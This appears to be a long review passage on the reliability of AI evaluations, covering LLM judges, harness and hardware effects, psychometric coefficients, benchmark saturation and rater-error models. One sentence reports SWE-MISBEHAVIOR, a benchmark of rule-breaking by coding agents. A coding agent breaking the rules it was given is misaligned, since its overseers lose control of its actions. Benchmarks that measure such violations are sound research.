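Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by three models under four prompts. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with a coefficient of about 0.93. Reliability was 0.74 when other models and prompts counted as acceptable alternatives. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

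### Judges, items and prompts in real evaluations

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two human raters with seven language models on essays by 30 students of Chinese and found the human scores more reliable overall. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to AI benchmarks under the name "total evaluation error".

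One of Messing's test cases was AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the study. Three judges rated 141 responses from four AI systems as safe or unsafe, with several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. Differences in the judges' overall strictness produced 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how wording changes affected each judge added 12.4%. Differences between responses in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. The general effect of wording and the variation between runs each contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was adequate in borderline cases.

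Messing projected from these components that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Increasing to five prompts and running each combination eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

The pattern was very different on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. Differences between questions within a category accounted for 72.2% of the variance in the average score, while all the effects of prompt wording combined accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing used the answer key to check the practical advice that follows from this. The best plan was to add questions first, then new wordings once the pool of 200 questions ran out. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times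 as much error for the same money.

The 2.7% share due to prompts depends on which wordings count as acceptable. Messing excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many truncated responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. This may help explain why other estimates are much larger. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Evaluators who report a small prompt effect should therefore list the prompts they used.

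A third test used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses to the same prompt. Three judges graded every match under five wordings of the judging prompt, and Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. A conventional 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the target reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that judge and wording instead of the target.

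Messing's interval contained the target at least 95% of the time, but this does not show that it had the right width. The interval allowed for judges and prompts outside the study, while the target was an average over the 15 combinations in the study. In simulations with that kind of target, the intervals covered it 99% to 100% of the time, so they were too wide. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the conventional interval than for Messing's.

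Three judges are also very few for estimating how much judges differ. In Kishore's simulated data, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Messing treats judges as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, so the 43.8% describes only those three judges, and another three could give a different figure. The main finding is more robust than that figure, since the three judge-related components made up 73% of the variance with all three judges and between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one of them.

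### Rankings and levels

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) tested a larger panel of models in finance, where researchers use language models to turn company documents into numbers. Seven models from seven developers scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions. The models used the same definitions and scales for 13 measures, including sentiment, integrity and political risk.

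Averaged across measures, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and 32.2% from models disagreeing about particular calls. This last share includes run-to-run variation, since each model scored each call once. Agreed differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores.

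Some disagreements were about what the measure meant. For a Best Buy call about import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave a political risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's gave zero, though both cited the tariff discussion. Precise rules did not solve the problem. When Boustanifar and Mansouri asked for the number of specific terms divided by the number of words, the share of variance from differences the models agreed on fell to 4%, partly because the models' word counts were badly wrong. Substituting the true word counts raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

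Averaging the seven models helps, but how much depends on the use of the scores. Two coefficients express the difference:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{residual}}^2/7} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2 + (\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{residual}}^2)/7}$$

The generalizability coefficient, $G$, measures the reliability of a ranking. It excludes the models' general leniency because the same panel scores every call. The dependability coefficient, $\Phi$, measures the reliability of the scores themselves. It includes leniency because a different panel could shift every score. Across the 13 measures, $G$ averaged 0.84 and $\Phi$ averaged 0.72. For uncertainty, a measure of how tentative the executives' language is, $G$ was 0.90 and $\Phi$ was 0.65. The panel could therefore rank the calls by uncertainty quite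 reliably, but classifying them by a fixed cut-off would have been much less dependable. Leniency matters in the same way when a panel of judges decides whether an AI system passes a safety threshold.

Newer models agree with each other more, though not completely. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with models that OpenAI and Google offered in September 2026. The correlation between the two developers' scores rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the ratio of specific terms and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of management's answers. For sentiment, it barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. Two developers and three measures are a small sample, but these results give no reason to expect that better models will soon make the choice of judge unimportant.

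### Comparing systems with the same judge

Run-to-run variation contributed almost nothing to the error in Messing's results, but Wang found that averaging over runs can make a comparison between two models much more precise. The findings differ partly because Messing studied the level of an average score, where all the variation between items and judges remains and run-to-run variation is small by comparison. Much of the variation between questions cancels in the paired differences that Wang studied. In the earlier example of two models whose chances of success correlate at 0.8, pairing raises the run-to-run share of the variance from 38% to 75%. The two studies also repeated different steps. For AILuminate, Messing repeated the judge's grading of a fixed response, so variation in the tested system's own answers counted as variation between items.

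When one judge grades both systems in a comparison, its general leniency cancels out, but any bias toward one system remains. Messing's model has no term for this interaction between system and judge.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured it with the system, rather than the item, as the object of measurement. Nine judges scored responses from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are public sets of open-ended prompts. Anand also assembled a fourth set of items on which systems' scores differed widely, and tested a slightly different group of systems on it. The study collected about 350,000 judgements in all.

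The error variance in a comparison of systems is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{1}{n_J}\left(\sigma_{SJ}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{SIJ}^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n_I n_R}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{SI}^2}{n_I}$$

where $S$ stands for the system, $n_R$ is the number of runs and $\sigma_E^2$ is run-to-run variance. The number of items appears under every term except the system-by-judge variance, $\sigma_{SJ}^2$. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

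$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{SJ}^2}$$

On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044 and the ceiling on reliability was 0.60, which implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.029. Adding more items therefore could not have raised reliability to the usual standard of 0.8.

| Item set | Ceiling for one judge, panel of nine | Ceiling for one judge, six current models | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
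|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The panel of nine included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. Anand considers the six current models the more realistic panel, and with them a single judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on the judges and the scoring method. When Anand replaced the generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

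Asking judges to choose between a system's response and a fixed baseline raised the ceiling to 0.986. That estimate covers only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its uncertainty range, 0.934, is above any ceiling for a single judge in the table. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to present each pair in both orders.

Anand also calculated that one judge, scoring MT-Bench's 80 items with the generic rubric, could detect a difference between two systems only if it was at least 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. Anand found 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench in published papers. Their median was 0.17 points, and all of them were below this threshold. The threshold may be too strict for many of these papers, because it applies to two systems drawn from a varied group. A new method and its baseline often share the same underlying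 model, and a judge may well treat them alike. Still, a small gain according to one judge is weak evidence of a gain according to others.

Human raters limit reliability in the same way. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate eight models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences. A conventional paired test over sentences found significant differences within 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the differences was significant. They calculated that three raters could not give a reliable ranking with any number of sentences, and that 290 sentences would need 27 raters. Even 27 looks too low, because the models' averages differed by less than disagreement among the raters alone would produce, so the usual estimate of the real variance between models is zero.

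### Harnesses and hardware

An AI agent needs software, called a harness, that gives the model instructions and a record of earlier steps, carries out the actions it chooses and determines when the run ends. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which changing only the harness raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

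Evaluators can treat the harness as a facet and cross it with the model. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. One model, Gemma 4, answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly in one harness and 77% in another. *How good is your harness?* found a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model. These results are compatible because the share due to the harness depends on the tasks and on how much the chosen models and harnesses differ.

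No fixed adjustment can remove a harness's effect on scores, because some harnesses suit some models better than others. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models with each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark.

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 covered 17 models, six harnesses and 22,198 attempts. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals separated none. These wider intervals are appropriate for claims about the models in general. A company that will use the leaderboard's harness can leave out the variance between harnesses, but it still has to account for the choice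 of tasks.

Time limits explain some of the differences in scores between harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap.

The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model, harness and tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts. Up to three times the recommended amounts, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, the test became easier because agents could use approaches that had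 been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 percentage points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than three percentage points unless the setups match. Repeating the test on the same machine would not reveal this error, because every run would have the same limits.

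Test software can also hide random error. The service that relayed Anand's requests to the judges cached their replies, and at first it returned a cached reply for 99.8% of the repeated gradings. As a result, the judges' run-to-run variance appeared to be zero. Anand caught the fault only because the study had logged an identifier for every reply.

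## Reliability coefficients and what moves them

A reliability coefficient computed from those cached replies would have been very close to 1, because almost every repeated grading matched the first. The definition of reliability uses true scores, which nobody can observe, so evaluators estimate reliability from how scores vary together. The estimate depends on what they repeated and what they scored.

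### The common formulas

The simplest method, test-retest reliability, measures the same things twice and correlates the results. If the true scores stay the same and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of scores is the true-score variance, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(X_1, X_2) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \rho$$

The condition about errors fails if a judge misreads a response in the same way both times, and the coefficient is then too high.

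Longer tests are more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Adding together $K$ equally good tests of the same ability multiplies the true-score variance by $K^2$ but the error variance only by $K$, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the combined test is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

Making a test with a reliability of 0.5 four times as long raises its reliability to 2/2.5 = 0.8. Doubling that length raises it only to 0.89.

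The formula also makes it possible to estimate reliability from a single sitting. The evaluator correlates scores on one half of the questions with scores on the other half, then sets $K = 2$ to correct for the halved length. The answer depends on how the evaluator splits the test, and Cronbach's alpha avoids this by averaging over all the possible splits. For $M$ questions,

$$\alpha = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

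where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of scores on question $j$ and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of total scores. If the questions have nothing in common, the total variance is just the sum of the question variances and alpha is zero. If the same test takers tend to do well on all of them, the total varies much more than that and alpha approaches 1. KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, is the same formula for right-or-wrong questions, where $\sigma_j^2 = p_j(1-p_j)$ and $p_j$ is the proportion who get question $j$ right.

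Developers of AI tests have started to report alpha. *Value Portrait* (2025), a test of the values that language models express, reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 and compares them with the conventional minimum of 0.70. A high alpha shows that the questions measure something in common, but it doesn't identify what they measure. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark with an alpha of 0.95 might be reliably measuring how much of the test leaked into the models' training data. Alpha also tends to understate reliability when some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than other questions do. McDonald's omega, a related coefficient, allows for such differences.

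### Dependence on spread

All these coefficients fall when the things measured are alike, as in the earlier example of closely matched models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports ratings of four qualities (fair, just, accurate and intelligent) from people and language models, with 210 trials per model in each condition. In one condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly the same ratings every time, and alpha was 0.64. The paper attributes this to the lack of variance rather than to conflict among the four items. In the other condition, the model gave a 7 on every item in every trial, so alpha was undefined (zero divided by zero) even though the ratings were perfectly consistent.

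That study treated trials of one model as separate respondents. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that other researchers treat a model as a single individual and check whether its answers stay the same when the test changes slightly. Variation between trials counts as real differences between respondents in the first approach and as error in the second.

### An experiment with known errors

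In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu tested whether KR-20 can reveal how accurate a judge is. The experiment used 210 constructed answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Zhu usually replaced a missing claim with a sentence about something closely related.

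Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on them were wrong. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing. For example, it gave one answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts. The second figure follows almost entirely from how Zhu built the answers. The variances of the ten claims sum to about 2.47, and the variance of the correct totals was about 4.67, so KR-20 is (10/9)(1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52. KR-20 is low because the claims were included at random, and an answer that contained one claim was only slightly more likely to contain another.

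The close match was partly luck. When Zhu added errors to the correct verdicts independently, at the judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors were clustered, with 46 of the 85 on three questions. Several errors in one answer raise its total, and KR-20 counts the increase as a real difference between answers. The data also came from only 13 questions, so the 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.073 to +0.074. The experiment shows that a judge with errors and one without can get the same KR-20, but not that errors leave KR-20 unchanged.

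Zhu then ran a simulation that varied the answers and the judge separately. Each answer's chance of containing a claim was drawn from a range, and the spread in the table below is the width of that range. A spread of zero means all answers had the same chance, while a spread of 0.8 means the chances were drawn from between 10% and 90%.

| Spread of the answers | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
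|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the answers. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time got a higher coefficient on widely varying answers than an error-free judge got on answers that were similar to each other.

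Zhu found the same problem with two statistics that look more like measures of accuracy. Both concern pass-or-fail decisions, and the figures here use a pass mark of five claims out of ten.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct | 0.93 | 1 |
| Dependability index for the pass mark | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

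The dependability index compares the true scores' average squared distance from the pass mark with that of the observed scores, so it is not the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision would match one based on a much longer checklist, so it counts the choice of these ten claims as a source of error even when every verdict is right. The flawed judge did slightly better than the perfect one on both statistics.

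### Whether a low coefficient means an incapable judge

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the judge from the responses by changing the prompt. They gave seven language models an original judging prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. To the ratings they fitted a graded response model:

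$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

$Y_{pj}$ is the rating of response $j$ under prompt $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the quality of the response as this judge perceives it, which is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own thresholds $b_{pk}$ for awarding at least $k$ points and its own sharpness $a_p$. The reliability of the judge is then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \overline{\sigma_j^2}}$$

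where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality and $\overline{\sigma_j^2}$ is the average uncertainty of the estimates.

The argument for this method is that raw scores mix the judge's behaviour with the quality of what it scores. One judge may also use all five points of a rating scale and another only the top three, which makes their thresholds hard to compare. Choi and colleagues instead compare the quality estimates, since using four prompts gives four estimates of the same quality. Following psychometric convention, they treat a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable. They write that a low value suggests the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

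Zhu agrees that varying the prompt gives real information about the judge but rejects this reading of a low value. The numerator of the reliability coefficient is the variance in quality among the responses scored, so a set of similar responses lowers the reliability of any judge. This remains true under the graded response model, even though it fixes the spread of $\theta$ at about 1 for every judge. If the responses are very similar, the model scales up their small differences to match that spread, which scales up the uncertainty too.

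The results support this objection. When the seven judges rated whether replies in a dialogue were understandable, their reliabilities were all between 0.34 and 0.53, although most of them exceeded 0.7 on the other qualities of the same replies. Understandability was a yes-or-no rating, which can carry only limited information about quality. If quality follows a bell curve and a judge always approves everything above a fixed line, its verdicts account for about 64% of the variance in quality when half the responses pass, but only 34% when 90% pass. A perfectly consistent judge could therefore have a reliability well below 0.7 if nearly all the replies were understandable.

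The rating scale mattered for other qualities too. Across the seven judges, reliability for naturalness ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale, with no change in the models' capability. Choi and colleagues suggest changing the scale when reliability is low.

Comparisons between judges are sounder when the judges rate the same responses on the same scale. GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.84 for helpfulness and GPT-4o mini had 0.67, and the responses cannot explain that gap. The more reliable judge may not be more accurate, though, because a mistake that a judge makes under all four prompts becomes part of its estimate of quality.

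What an evaluator can learn about a judge depends on what the study varies.

| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one prompt, one grading | How consistently the checklist items rank these responses | The judge's share of the error |
| Repeated grading with the same prompt | Run-to-run variation | Errors that recur in every run |
| Several wordings of the prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Errors common to all wordings |
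| Correct verdicts for comparison | The judge's error rates and their direction | Its accuracy on other kinds of response |

Repeated grading can be an especially misleading test of reliability. In Zhu's pilot, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, so the test-retest reliability was 1.000, as it would have been even if every score were wrong. Varying the wording would be more informative, but a few wordings are not enough for a precise estimate. Zhu simulated studies with three wordings and a judge that always gave the same scores for a given wording. The average reliability was 0.865, but the middle 90% of studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

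### Reliability at different levels of ability

A single coefficient also hides differences in how precisely a test measures weaker and stronger models. A test may separate weak models from average ones very well but barely distinguish the best models from each other. Item response theory, which includes the graded response model, can show this because it estimates a test's precision at each level of ability.

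The mixed model described earlier, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, has the form of a Rasch model, the simplest in the family. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more general version:

$$P_{ij} = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates models with ability above that difficulty from those below. The floor $c_i$ allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling $d_i$ allows for slips by very able models. Setting $a_i = 1$, $c_i = 0$ and $d_i = 1$ gives the Rasch model.

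In the Rasch model, a question that a test taker gets right with probability $P$ contributes $P(1-P)$ to the test's information. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, $I(\theta)$. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this to define conditional reliability, the reliability of the test at a particular ability:

$$\rho(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma_\theta^2}$$

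where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of ability across the group. With 100 questions of equal difficulty and an ability variance of 1, the results are as follows.

| Chance of answering each question correctly | Information | Conditional reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 |
| 97% | 2.9 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.0 | about 0 |

Reliability drops sharply because a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few mistakes for its ability to be estimated precisely. In log-odds, the difference between 97% and 99% accuracy is about as large as the difference between 50% and 75%. On this test, the difference between 50% and 75% is 3.6 times its standard error, but the difference between 97% and 99% is slightly less than its standard error.

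Reliability falls near the ceiling even though the error bar on the percentage shrinks from 5 points at 50% to 1 point at 99%, because the gaps between models' percentages shrink even faster.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Individual questions can be saturated too. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions and had to drop 1,685 of the questions (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of benchmark questions provided almost no information at some levels of ability, and that the problem was worst for the weakest and strongest models. Part of the problem came from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those estimates largely avoided the loss of information.

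Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the score gap between the first and fifth models on each leaderboard by its standard error to get $R$. They then computed the index $e^{-R^2}$, which is 1 when the five models are tied. On 29 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, so the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors.

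That count depends heavily on how the study calculated the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the study replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counted as having 100, which made its standard error ten times too large. With the actual numbers of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category, out of five, although their order changed little. The 29 are therefore benchmarks whose top scores are close together, and on the larger ones a proper statistical test might still distinguish the leading models.

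The index can also be high when the leading models' scores are close together but far below a perfect score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Saturation also requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling. Saturation of a valid benchmark can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index, partly because the number of questions is in the index's formula. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with private questions did no better than public ones, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to conclude that keeping questions private doesn't help.

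Making a saturated test longer is an inefficient way to improve its reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the new questions are as informative as the old ones, and the old ones provide very little information about a model that gets 99% of them right. It would take about 2,500 similar questions to measure that model as precisely as 100 questions that it gets right half the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the same pattern on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, where questions are most informative when their difficulty is close to the model's ability.

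## Agreement between human raters and models of their errors

When people grade outputs, evaluators usually check reliability by having two or more raters score some of the same outputs and measuring how often they agree. Agreement coefficients share a weakness with KR-20 in that they depend on what the raters scored as well as on the raters. They also can't show which rater is right when raters disagree. Statistical models of rater error can estimate this, but they require stronger assumptions.

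### Agreement coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two raters check 100 outputs for safety. Each calls 95 of them safe, and they agree on 92.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 1 |

If both had labelled at random, each still calling 95% of outputs safe, they would have agreed on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with this chance agreement $P_e$:

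$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, reports a similar case. Its two raters chose the label "agree" 95.0% of the time and matched on 90.4% of items, slightly less than expected by chance, so kappa was −0.011. The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement differently. With two labels, AC1 sets $P_e = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of one label, so $P_e$ is small when one label is much more common than the other. AC1 was 0.894 for the medical questions and would be 0.91 in the safety example.

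Researchers disagree about which figure to believe. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of commercial recommendations by different companies' AI systems, reports 95.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.29, and calls the kappa "more honest". The table of counts is more useful than either coefficient. Rater A flagged five outputs as unsafe, and rater B flagged only one of those. These raters are unreliable for finding unsafe outputs, and AC1 hides this because it mostly reflects their agreement on safe ones.

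A low kappa is weaker evidence that the raters are careless when one label is rare. Take two raters who are each right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe outputs and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the outputs are unsafe, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. Conventional descriptions such as "fair" for a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 therefore mean little without the label frequencies. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 between a Gemini judge and human annotators on one kind of violation and slightly below zero on two rare kinds. The paper attributes the low figures to rarity, but the judge may also be bad at recognising those violations. A sample with more of them would help distinguish the two explanations.

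On a rating scale, a near miss should count for less than a large disagreement. Weighted kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ab}\,O_{ab}}{\sum w_{ab}\,E_{ab}}$$

$O_{ab}$ is the share of outputs that one rater scores $a$ and the other scores $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance. With the common quadratic weights, $w_{ab} = (a-b)^2$, so a disagreement between 7 and 6 has a weight of 1 and a disagreement between 7 and 1 has a weight of 36.

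Krippendorff's alpha (a different coefficient from Cronbach's) has the same form, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, missing ratings and several types of scale. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha is roughly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes them as equivalent. Kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies and alpha from everyone's labels pooled, so the two match closely only when both raters use each label at similar rates, as in the safety example. For continuous scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. One version excludes differences in raters' leniency from error, much as the coefficient $G$ does, and another includes them, much as $\Phi$ does.

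### Agreement and accuracy

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time, so a label they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree and have a kappa of 1, but 20% of their labels are still wrong.

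Agreement coefficients such as percent agreement and kappa also treat raters alike, so they don't show which rater is more accurate when two disagree. An evaluator needs to know this to correct the labels.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They developed it for patient records, in which different doctors may record different things about the same patient. The model estimates $\pi_k$, the share of items whose true category is $k$, and $\theta_{jkl}$, the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ to an item whose true category is $k$. Because each category has its own error rates, the model can distinguish a rater who flags too many items from one who misses too many.

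Suppose raters A, B and C label 1,000 outputs as safe or unsafe. The algorithm can start by provisionally treating the majority vote as correct, which classes 224 outputs as unsafe. It then compares each rater's labels with the majority vote. A and B each flag 88% of the unsafe outputs and 8% of the safe ones, while C flags 61% and 21%.

Next, the algorithm uses these rates to reconsider every output. By Bayes' rule,

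$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

where $z_i$ is the true category of output $i$ and $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label for it. Consider an output that A and C flagged but B did not. The product for "unsafe" is 0.224 × 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.61, or about 0.0145. For "safe" it is 0.776 × 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.21, or about 0.0122. The probability that the output is unsafe is therefore 0.0145/(0.0145 + 0.0122), or 54%.

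The algorithm then estimates the error rates again, counting this output as 54% unsafe and 46% safe, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure" in their abstract.

| Raters who flagged the output | Outputs | Majority vote | After one round | Final probability unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 83 | unsafe | 99% | 98% |
| A and B | 87 | unsafe | 94% | 93% |
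| C and either A or B | 54 | unsafe | 54% | 33% |
| Either A or B alone | 126 | safe | 17% | 14% |
| C alone | 163 | safe | 1% | 1% |
| Nobody | 487 | safe | 0% | 0% |

The final estimates are that A and B flag 90% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones, that C flags 50% of unsafe outputs and 25% of safe ones, and that 20% of outputs are unsafe. When only two raters flag an output, the probability that it is unsafe depends on which two. If A and B flag it, it is almost certainly unsafe. If C and one of the others flag it, it is probably safe, because C's flags carry little information and most outputs are safe. A rater whose labels were unrelated to the truth would have no effect on the result.

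*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators whose error rates depended on an item's true category, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels, and weighting each vote by the annotator's overall reliability did no better. Dawid–Skene, which estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each true category, recovered 88.1%.

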